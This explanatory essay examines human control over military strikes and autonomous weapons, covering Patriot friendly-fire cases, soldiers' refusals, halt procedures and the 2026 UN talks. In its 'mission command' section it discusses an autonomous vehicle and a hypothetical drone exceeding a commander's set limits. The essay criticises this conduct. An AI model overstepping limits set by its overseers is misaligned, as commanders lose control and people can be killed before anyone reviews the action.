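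Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. In early April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker then searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18.

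The new safeguard had in effect made consent a requirement again, but the officer gave it without realising. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

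The shootdowns also show that a system can be dangerous even if it rarely makes mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements. A crew that trusted an alarm because the computer was nearly always right about aircraft would have greatly underestimated the chance that the target was friendly.

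People are also bad at staying alert for rare alarms. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and doubts that any amount of training makes supervision reliable.

*Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases, offers a rival explanation based on how the military buys and develops software. The two explanations are compatible. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had revealed the misclassification problem before the war, but developers didn't fully fix it and trainers didn't teach crews about it. The officer at battalion headquarters was therefore dealing with a risk that others had known about for years.

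Taking the decision to fire away from the machine also had risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Patriots had probably destroyed all nine of the earlier ones, which is a strong argument for letting a machine fire at a missile without waiting for human permission. A drone looking for trucks on a road rarely has to fire that quickly.

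A pilot at the controls does not guarantee correct identification either. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident as saying that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was believed to be responsible.

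### Machines that cannot refuse

Another objection to autonomous weapons is that they could carry out orders that are wrong from the start. Massacres have usually needed many people, any of whom might refuse, delay or report what is happening, as Hildreth and Thompson did. If software carries out the same order, nobody at the scene is left to object. Human rights groups warn of swarms programmed to kill everyone carrying a poster or speaking a certain language, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*.

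The number of people involved matters even if refusals are rare. If an atrocity takes 50 people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 64 percent. If three people can program machines to do it, the chance falls to 6 percent. Real refusals aren't independent, and one person's refusal rarely stops a massacre. Hildreth's refusal only delayed the village's destruction. But a person who refuses is also a witness, and Thompson's report led to the order that ended the killing.

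The best-known reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine feels no fear, so it doesn't have to shoot first to save itself. It also doesn't get angry when a comrade dies or tire after many strikes. If fear, revenge and exhaustion cause many civilian deaths, weapons that aren't subject to them might kill fewer civilians.

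The ICRC says that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation, with no better outcomes for civilians. People chose most of the targets in those wars, so this is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. It is better evidence that an army with more precise weapons won't necessarily use them to spare civilians.

The two arguments are about different crimes. Fear and anger lead soldiers to kill people their orders protect, while a soldier's ability to refuse matters when the order is to kill those people. An army with decent orders and frightened soldiers might therefore do less harm with machines, but a government that wants a massacre would find machines more obedient than conscripts. Unfortunately, both can use the same weapon, and weapons built for that army can spread to that government.

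Developers could program a weapon to reject some orders, such as an attack on any site on a no-strike list. It would reject them every time, while a tired crew might not. But a commander who wanted the attack could have a technician remove the rule, and the technician would be the only person left who could refuse.

### A soldier who is surrendering

Suppose a soldier in a trench drops his rifle and raises his hands towards a small armed drone 100 metres away. The laws of war forbid attacking someone who clearly shows that he is surrendering, so the drone must not strike him.

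An operator with a working video link can recognise a gesture of surrender and improvise a way to accept it, as a Ukrainian crew did near Bakhmut. Another operator might attack anyway, out of anger or because he suspects a trick. One publicised surrender is not enough evidence to estimate how often each response occurs.

Suppose the operator had already marked the man when jamming cut the link. The man's outline changes slightly when he raises his hands, but guidance software built only to follow him keeps following him.

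A drone that chooses its own targets would need software that recognises surrender. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told WGCU that current technology can't read signs of surrender in context as a person can. A man with raised arms may be throwing a grenade, and a wounded man lying still can look like a sniper. If the drone spared everyone who raised his arms, some soldiers would raise theirs and then go back to fighting. That is illegal, but commanders would come under pressure to make the software accept fewer surrenders.

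Software's one real advantage would be speed. At 20 metres per second, the drone reaches the trench in five seconds. An operator may need most of that time to notice the gesture and respond, while software that recognised it could turn the drone away within a fraction of a second.

The argument from fear is much weaker in this case. A machine can wait before firing because only the machine is at risk, but the same is true of a drone whose operator sits several kilometres away. That benefit comes from remoteness and doesn't require software to choose the target. Freedom from anger does come from autonomy, but it doesn't help the soldier unless the software can recognise his raised hands as surrender. On present evidence, he is safer with a person watching. If the link is likely to fail, he might be safer still with a drone that could also recognise surrender and break off the attack by itself.

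### Command over the mission

Some researchers think trying to control each attack is the wrong aim. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating an autonomous machine like a junior officer under "mission command", where the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to proceed. The researchers argue that constant control depends on radio links that an enemy will attack, and that it loses the speed armies want from these machines.

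They illustrate the idea with a fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before any change of route that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour, but the vehicle is in a radio dead zone and can't get its request through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

This behaviour is sensible in an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a commander forbids attacks within 100 metres of a house, and a drone without a link finds its target 93 metres from one. By the same reasoning, the drone could relax the limit to achieve its mission and ask for approval later. The commander could turn the ambulance back, but the people in the house might be dead before anyone reviewed the strike.

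The comparison with a junior officer also leaves out that armies can give lieutenants freedom partly because a lieutenant may realise an order has become pointless or criminal, and stop. A veto requires that kind of restraint, but the vehicle did more than the commander had allowed. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines and that commanders would need realistic training with them.

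Devitt is credited with the term "meaningful human command", and her 2023 version is easier to reconcile with a veto. It borrows from advance directives, in which patients state what doctors may do if the patients can no longer be asked. A commander would likewise approve a set of tightly limited actions beforehand. The commander would still have to foresee a great deal, but the machine would not be allowed to reinterpret the limits.

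Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that people shouldn't hand over interpretation to agents built on large language models, which can turn a plain-language goal into a plan and carry it out. In one example, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to work out which one. The agent decides which sensors to use, which reports to rely on and when it has enough evidence. The commander may approve the result, but the agent has made most of the judgements behind it. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents, particularly those that combine battlefield data or manage a battle in lethal operations, can't justifiably be used for the foreseeable future.

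By contrast, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

An obvious objection to Davidovic is that human staff also interpret evidence before a commander sees it. At Uruzgan, staff changed reports of children to "early teens" without any help from software. But the commander could have questioned them, and one of them could have refused to pass on the weaker version. An agent can also answer questions, though a fluent explanation doesn't prove that it weighed the evidence properly. Experiments could measure whether commanders catch fewer errors with agents than with human staff, but Davidovic's argument is conceptual.

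Some human judgement seems necessary even if commanders gain a lot from delegation. For a drone that hunts vehicles, a reasonable minimum would be that a person who knows the area sets the limits, the software can never relax them, and the drone, if it loses its link, may finish an attack only on a target a person has chosen. Jamming would then prevent some lawful attacks. A Patriot battery facing a ballistic missile can't meet that standard, so its crew must use their judgement to decide when to switch on the automatic mode, and they need to know that it is on.

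## Who may refuse an order to strike, and what refusal costs

A crew member with a clear picture and a working abort switch may still be under orders to attack. The law sometimes requires that person to refuse, but only if they know enough about the target or the order. Refusing can end their career without saving anyone, because a commander may give the order to another crew.

### The duty to cancel an attack

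Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

The drafters limited several other precautions to people who plan or decide on attacks, but they did not limit the duty to cancel. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, interprets the duty as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners didn't know. For example, a crew that sees a protective emblem on a building it was sent to destroy as a command post must hold fire, report the emblem and ask for confirmation, and may not attack if none comes. The Kunduz crew also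 asked for confirmation, but got it from people who could not see the building.

During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners at a headquarters and a pilot in the air each called off a strike that had already begun. In the first case, aircraft had attacked a convoy several times when the planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled the operation when they heard that the convoy included civilian vehicles. In the second, a pilot attacking a radar noticed a church nearby after releasing a guided weapon, and steered the weapon into some woods.

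Proportionality is much harder for one pilot to judge. If planners want to stop an army by destroying every bridge over a river, the crew attacking one bridge may see little military gain, because the advantage comes from destroying them all. Some lawyers have concluded that only the people who give such orders should be criminally responsible. Quéguiner answers with the case of a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge he is about to hit. The driver can't assume that the planners knew about them, so he must at least pause and ask.

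More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, Canada, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. However, the ICRC also lists the duty to cancel as Rule 19 of customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined the protocol. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a 2023 change that requires American attackers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

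### Orders that are plainly unlawful

The duty to cancel covers orders that were lawful when given but that new facts have made unlawful to carry out. Other orders are unlawful from the start. Green (1993) writes in *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict* that customary law requires a subordinate to disobey an order so manifestly illegal that he must or ought to have known it was unlawful. In a memo on the law of war, Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, likewise told American troops to refuse "clearly illegal orders" to violate that law.

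William Calley argued at his court-martial that he had followed orders at My Lai. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) explains that this defence fails if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful. American officers now learn to refuse orders to fire on noncombatants or to kill people who surrender, which are easy to recognise as unlawful because the order itself describes the crime.

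According to an ICRC teaching text, soldiers who obey an illegal order are guilty of a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it illegal. Perceptual distance can hide those circumstances from a sensor operator. An order to destroy a white truck sounds lawful whoever is inside. If the truck is carrying a family but the operator has only a blurred image and a briefing about an enemy commander, the operator has neither the evidence to justify refusing nor a duty to refuse, and has probably committed no crime by helping to fire.

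An army could reduce each person's legal risk by telling them less. Quéguiner responds that responsibility lies with whoever has the information, so intelligence staff answer for unreliable intelligence and commanders for careless decisions. That may be a fair way to assign blame afterwards, but it does little to protect civilians, because the people who know enough to be blamed may not be able to stop the missile.

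The law is harder to apply when an operator has doubts about a target than when the operator is unaware of any problem. If the sensor operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the truck is carrying a family, it is not yet "apparent" that the target is civilian, and the order is not manifestly unlawful. The people who decide on an attack must look for more information when they are in doubt, but they may not know about the sensor operator's doubts unless the operator reports them.

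An order can look unlawful to an officer before anyone has seen a target. On 6 April 2026, President Trump threatened to destroy every bridge and power plant in Iran. International Business Times UK's *Retired US General Says US Military Leaders Are Duty-Bound* (2026) reports that more than 100 international law experts considered this a threat to commit war crimes. A particular bridge can be a lawful target, but an order to destroy every bridge doesn't let officers judge each one separately.

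A crew can know the facts about a target and still not know whether striking it is lawful. *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026) reports that US forces had killed 223 people in at least 68 strikes on alleged drug-trafficking boats by late September 2026. The UN expert Ben Saul found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were murders. The Trump administration says they are lawful and that the United States is in an armed conflict with the traffickers. Crews cannot resolve that dispute by observing a boat more closely. The Detroit News' *U.S. boat strikes killed over 200 people. Service members have questions* found no record of troops refusing these orders, although at least a handful had sought legal advice.

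### Who can stop a drone strike

Wes Bryant, a former air controller who directed hundreds of American strikes, told Campbell that "anyone can raise a hand" and say that a strike is wrong. But an objection stops a strike only if someone with the power to stop it listens. Some strikes have no ground controller, and the exact powers vary between countries and missions, but they are typically divided like this.

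| Person | Power to stop the strike | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Can refuse to release the weapon | Another crew may take over |
| Sensor operator | Can refuse to guide the weapon, or move the laser off the target | Cannot divert a weapon that guides itself |
| Intelligence analyst | None, but can report doubts | Others may weaken the report or fail to pass it on |
| Ground controller | Can withhold clearance or call an abort | May not see the target |
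| Commander | Can refuse approval or cancel the strike | A higher commander may overrule the decision |
| Military lawyer | Usually none, but can advise the commander | The commander may disagree or never hear the advice |

At Uruzgan, the screeners and the military lawyer had the best reasons for doubt, but they could only advise.

Junior members of a team may also know too little to object. One Air Force special operations veteran told Campbell that a helicopter's door gunner might know only that the targets were some kind of drug traffickers. An analyst is more likely to know of a reason not to fire but, unlike the gunner, cannot physically decline to do so.

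### A B-52 pilot who stopped flying

Captain Michael Heck told his wing commander on 26 December 1972 that he would fly no more bombing missions. He had flown 175 in B-52s. The United States was then heavily bombing the area around Hanoi and Haiphong in North Vietnam. In this campaign, B-52 crews bombed from several miles up, mostly at night, so Heck had little chance of seeing anyone below. He objected that the war's goals did not justify the mass destruction and killing.

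Some Pentagon staff suggested that Heck had combat fatigue, and a senior Air Force officer implied that he was afraid. North Vietnam was shooting down B-52s, but Heck said he would also refuse the safe missions over South Vietnam, and even a ground job supervising the loading of bombs.

The Air Force moved Heck to administrative work and refused him both non-combatant status as a conscientious objector and an honourable discharge. An investigating officer recommended a court-martial. In February 1973 the Air Force accepted his resignation on "other than honorable" terms, the worst discharge an officer could receive without a court-martial. Heck said he should have acted earlier. The bombing had continued without him until 29 December 1972, when the United States halted it as North Vietnam agreed to resume talks.

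### The Israeli pilots' letter

In September 2003, 27 Israeli air force pilots published a letter refusing to take part in air strikes on Palestinian population centres. They called such orders illegal and immoral and condemned Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza. According to Sojourners, they offered to keep flying defensive missions.

For most of the pilots, the turning point came in July 2002, when the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of the Hamas military leader Salah Shehade, killing him and at least 14 other people, most of them children by some accounts. McGreal (2003), in *Israeli pilots’ revolt ruffles feathers*, quotes a captain who thought that anyone could work out what such a bomb would do to the surrounding buildings, so whoever chose it had decided to kill innocent people. The captain could conclude this from the bomb's size and the address, without seeing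 the victims.

Knowing about unseen victims evidently doesn't affect everyone in the same way. The air force's commander, Major General Dan Halutz, also knew about the deaths, and he defended the bombing as morally correct. The Forward's *Rhetoric Escalates Over Pilots’ Rebellion* quotes him as saying that he felt only "a slight bump in the airplane" when a bomb was released.

Heck and the Israeli pilots objected to a whole kind of attack, so they could refuse on principle, without having to see who would be hit. A pilot who accepts such attacks can't tell from principle alone that the man in the white truck is the wrong one.

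Only nine of the signers were still on active duty. CBS News' *Some Israeli Pilots Refuse Strikes* reported that Halutz grounded them, along with several flight instructors, and gave the active-duty pilots a few days to retract. More than 30 pilots eventually endorsed the letter, according to McGreal, but four withdrew. One worked for the airline El Al, which had threatened to dismiss him, and another had lost a civilian job.

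Yonatan Shapira, a helicopter pilot who helped organise the letter, described his discharge to Shanmugathas (2024) in *From 'Zionist Dream' to Dissent*. Shapira had asked for a trial so that a court would examine whether the strikes were legal, but the air force did not want one. It would also have struggled to bring a charge, because none of the signers had disobeyed a particular order. The discharge letter instead cited a television interview given in uniform without permission. Shapira thinks the pilots' high social standing protected them from prison. Dozens of Israeli reservists in the ground forces had already gone to jail for refusing to serve in the occupied territories.

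### When another crew takes the mission

A month after the letter, Israeli missiles aimed at a car in Gaza's Nuseirat refugee camp killed 14 civilians. Halutz had dismissed the signers as a handful among thousands of pilots, and so few refusals are unlikely to stop strikes when an air force has spare crews. If an air force has 200 qualified crews and needs 40 for a campaign, the first 160 refusals would change who flew without cancelling any missions.

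Who refuses matters more than how many refuse. Most of the 27 no longer flew combat missions, and Shapira's job had been to transport troops, so grounding him took no bomber pilot out of the campaign. CBS News also cited an Israeli newspaper report that dozens of Apache pilots, who carried out most of the air strikes, had taken concerns to their commander. The air force would have found those pilots much harder to replace if they had refused together.

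For a single strike, a refusal fails to prevent the attack only if nobody with authority cancels it, another crew is available in time, and that crew goes ahead. Let q be the chance that the refuser's reason persuades someone to cancel the strike, a the chance that another crew is available if nobody does, and r the chance that the other crew also refuses. If there is time for only one replacement, then

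P(strike prevented | first crew refuses) = 1 − (1 − q) × a × (1 − r)

In these invented examples, one replacement crew in ten would refuse.

| Target | Does the crew give a persuasive reason? | q | a | Chance the refusal prevents the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House that will be there tomorrow | No | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| House that will be there tomorrow | Yes | 0.6 | 1 | 64% |
| Truck about to disappear into a city | No | 0 | 0.2 | 82% |
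| Truck about to disappear into a city | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 93% |

A refusal is therefore most likely to stop a strike by itself when the target is about to disappear. If the target is fixed, the person refusing usually has to persuade someone to cancel the strike. Hildreth reported his objection to a general and the village still burned within days, so giving a reason helps only if the listener is willing to act on it. Someone who quietly avoids a flight, as a few drone crew members did, gives nobody a reason to cancel the strike.

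In the earlier example, a crew had a 0.30 chance of stopping a wrongful strike. If the target were a house and the crew gave no reason for refusing, the chance of preventing the strike altogether would be only 0.03.

A refusal that only delays a strike can still save lives if the problem is temporary. If a crew refuses because a child has climbed into the truck, the child may have gone home before the next attempt. But if the driver is the wrong man, the delay helps only if someone discovers the mistake in time.

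Commanders sometimes let a refusal stand. In Democracy Now!'s 2006 *Fmr. Israeli Air Force Captain Reports Israeli Pilots Deliberately Missing Targets*, Shapira described a fighter pilot in Lebanon who was ordered to attack a house on a hill and fired beside it instead. By the pilot's account, commanders later told him this was fine. If so, they may have shared his doubts or thought the house wasn't worth a second attempt. The story is second-hand and doesn't establish whether anybody was inside.

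The replacement crew may be more likely to refuse if they know about the first refusal, just as Milgram's volunteers were more likely to refuse after their companions did. Commanders can prevent this influence by keeping the first refusal quiet, and a machine would not respond to it.

Dismissing people who refuse can also weaken the veto for later strikes. Suppose 10 crews in 100 would object to a doubtful strike 90 percent of the time and the other 90 would object 30 percent of the time. The average objection rate is 36 percent, and it falls to 30 percent once the 10 most reluctant crews leave. This is a reason for someone with doubts to stay and object case by case, but a person could use the same argument to justify taking part in almost anything. The law does not excuse obeying a manifestly unlawful order on the grounds that a replacement would have obeyed it.

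### Making it safer to object

The immediate incentives favour obedience. A soldier who refuses an order that the military considers lawful may face punishment at once, while prosecution for obeying an unlawful one is rare and usually comes years later. Calley was the only soldier convicted over My Lai. American court-martial rules also allow a court to infer that an order was lawful unless it was patently illegal, so a soldier who refuses in a doubtful case takes a serious risk.

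Conscientious objector status gives little protection to someone who refuses a particular strike. American rules require an objection to war in any form, which excludes someone willing to fight but unwilling to bomb a certain house. Under those rules, the Israeli pilots, who offered to keep flying defensive missions, would not have qualified. Interest in objector status has still risen. The New Republic's *Conscientious Objectors Trying to Flee Military Skyrocket Under Trump* reports that one American organisation helped about 140 applicants in the months after the Iran war began, compared with about 50 in a normal year.

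*When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that officers need to be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. American law already protects lawful communications with Congress and with inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the armed forces. Shulkitas would add a duty to put certain concerns in writing and copy an inspector general, while the commander would keep control of the decision. The proposal covers lawful orders that might damage the constitution, not doubtful targets, but a similar record could help when many crews each notice part of a problem, because five separate complaints about outdated target files would be harder to dismiss than one.

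A written complaint is too slow to stop a missile that will hit in 25 seconds. An armed force could also let anyone on the strike team, including an analyst, call an immediate halt. The crew would then have to hold their fire or, if they had already launched the weapon, divert it if they still could. Air forces already do something similar in training, where any pilot who sees danger can call "knock it off" and everyone stops manoeuvring.

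Giving more people the power to halt a strike would lead to more mistaken halts. Suppose six people each have a 30 percent chance of halting a wrongful strike and a 2 percent chance of halting a lawful one. If any one of them could halt a strike and they judged independently, the group would halt 88 percent of wrongful strikes and 11 percent of lawful ones. Out of 50 wrongful strikes and 950 lawful ones, it would halt about 44 wrongful and 108 lawful strikes. The figure of 44 is optimistic because the six would often be looking at the same video, so their judgments would not be independent. The 108 mistaken halts are tolerable if most last a few minutes, but much less so if the target is about to attack someone.

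A commander would therefore need the power to lift a halt after hearing the reason directly from the person who called it. The commander's name and explanation should go on record, and the armed force should protect people who call a halt in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Without that protection, crew members would soon learn to wait until they were certain, and by then it may be too late.

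The halt should apply to the target as well as the crew. If one crew stops because a building looks like a school, the next crew should see that warning before receiving the same coordinates, and someone should have to resolve it before anyone attacks. Otherwise, a commander could get around the halt by giving the mission to a crew that hadn't heard the objection.

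## What rules on human control require

No treaty requires armed forces to let every member of a strike team halt a strike. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed human control of weapons since 2014, but only for autonomous weapons. In September 2026 they agreed that these weapons need "control and human judgment". Russia and Austria could both accept that phrase, largely because it does not specify what a person must be able to do after the weapon is launched.

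### Control that means something

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted people to control each attack, as well as the decision to deploy a weapon. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only. In their briefing paper for the group, Roff and Moyes argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, has no real control. A reviewer with 36 seconds per target is close to that position.

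Roff and Moyes listed what real control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user must have accurate information about the weapon, its purpose and its surroundings. People must be able to exercise judgement and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. The list covers most of what a veto requires, but omits the operator's willingness to object.

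Article 36 (2024) supported a sentence in a UN draft that also counted weapons as autonomous if they needed "only nominal human input after activation". The sentence would have stopped governments from avoiding the rules by having an operator approve strikes as a formality. By December 2025, it was no longer in the draft.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Their second, tracing, requires that its acts can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible. Both adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility,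 in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

In the white truck case, a child climbing in is a reason to hold fire. A weapon tracks that reason if the child's arrival would cause an operator or software to divert the weapon. Engineers could test this in a simulator by changing one fact at a time. Tracking does not necessarily require anyone to watch the truck or hold an abort switch.

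A weapon can therefore have a veto without meaningful control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have stopped the missile, but their system did not respond to the aircraft being friendly. Tracing was also weak, because nobody had taught the crew that the system could fail this way. A weapon might also meet both conditions without a veto, as may have happened in Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields, where the targets were easy to recognise.

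The word "relevant" in the first condition is hard to define. If it means the commander's own reasons, a drone that carries out a massacre as ordered tracks them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, which excludes the massacre, but someone must still decide which moral reasons a weapon has to respond to, and soldiers who refuse orders are often disputing which moral reasons should count.

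### The American standard

The main requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is that designers allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The requirement does not use the word "control". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon can be enough without manual control.

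The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These safeguards are useful, but they don't guarantee that an operator can stop each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite them without asking anyone outside the US government.

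It may already be doing so. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 was due in early September. In mid-November, an AFP story in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American position. The phrase is flexible enough to fit the revised targeting doctrine, in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it.

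France's policy is stricter but similarly worded. It rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons and allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien told AFP that the scope of this control also varies with the system and the circumstances.

### Limits set by AI suppliers

American companies that sell AI to the military have also set limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the best models were not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

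OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The published wording bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it sounds because the main Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon can change that policy.

A supplier's refusal, like that of the Israeli pilots who objected to a whole kind of attack, applies before there is a particular target. It may prevent nothing if a competitor takes the contract. It also does not cover decision-support systems. Claude was reportedly running on Maven during the strikes on Iran, where people still formally approved the targets.

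### The Red Cross position

In 2021, the ICRC called for bans on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on targets, time, area and scale, together with effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation".

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ban would protect a man in a trench with his hands up better than a veto would, because it doesn't rely on a video link or on an operator noticing him in five seconds.

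The remaining weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank rarely becomes a civilian object, but the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries the soldiers, and a weapon searching for that kind of bus might not detect the change when civilians board it again.

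The ICRC's delegate said in September 2026 that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC doesn't think existing law always requires them to control the weapon directly. A commander could sometimes control its effects by choosing a narrow target type and a small area before launch.

### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, their expert group adopted a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the elements' definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and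 engaging a target" and causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, interpreted the definition as depending on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a Patriot battery is presumably covered even when its crew has set it to require their permission to fire. The definition excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that personnel have selected, such as a particular formation.

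The definition therefore covers a drone that hunts for military trucks along a road, but apparently not one sent against a particular convoy that a person has identified, even if software picks the truck. If a family's car has joined the convoy, the drone could attack that car without anyone having looked at it.

The dispute over human control was partly about word order. The December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the last week of talks, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the delegates' reasons. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain said human mechanisms were only one part of how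 armed forces control their weapons. Pakistan objected that only people can limit a weapon's area or keep the power to switch it off, and warned that if the text called only the judgment human, someone might conclude that a machine could control itself.

A more important disagreement was about what people must be able to do after launch. Under the chair's proposal, they could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway thought this implied that a decision before activation was always enough, although attackers must cancel an attack when new facts show that it is unlawful. Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates.

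The Irish proposal comes closest to requiring a human veto of any wording in the transcript. Singapore called it impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and said it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgment to the weapon at the moment the law required them to make one.

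Norway's reply deals fairly well with air defence, because a crew can make most of the necessary judgments before switching to automatic mode. The clause would matter much more for a drone that spends an hour looking for trucks, because a commander who learns that the road has filled with families needs some way to reach the drone. Pakistan made the related point that care and capacity are different. A commander could act with great care and still launch a weapon that nobody could recall.

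The adopted text uses the reversed phrase. Italy's delegate described the control as direct or indirect. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Mexico said afterwards that it had wanted a clearer definition of human judgment and control.

The group also made late cuts to the text, removing references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Brazil complained that the final version no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

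Dropping predictability seems the most serious of these cuts for a veto. People who control a weapon indirectly, by setting limits before launch, depend on it behaving as expected. A commander who could only set a target type and an area on a map lacks even the partial protection against surprises that a working abort switch gives an operator.

### Four tests of each standard

A rule that fully protected a veto would ensure that someone can see the target, has time to decide, can abort the attack and may refuse without being punished. None of the main standards ensures all four. The table uses the December 2025 draft of the UN text.

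| Standard | Must a person see the target? | Must they have time to decide? | Must they be able to abort? | May they refuse without penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | No, but they need accurate information about the context | Yes | Yes, through timely intervention | Not addressed |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No | No | Not if the weapon itself responds to the right reasons | Not addressed |
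| US directive | No | Only as far as is "appropriate" | Partly, through procedures for switching functions off | Not addressed |
| Red Cross | No, but the weapon may not target people | Yes, enough to supervise and intervene | Yes | Not addressed |
| UN draft, December 2025 | No | No | Recommended, but automatic self-deactivation would do | Not addressed |

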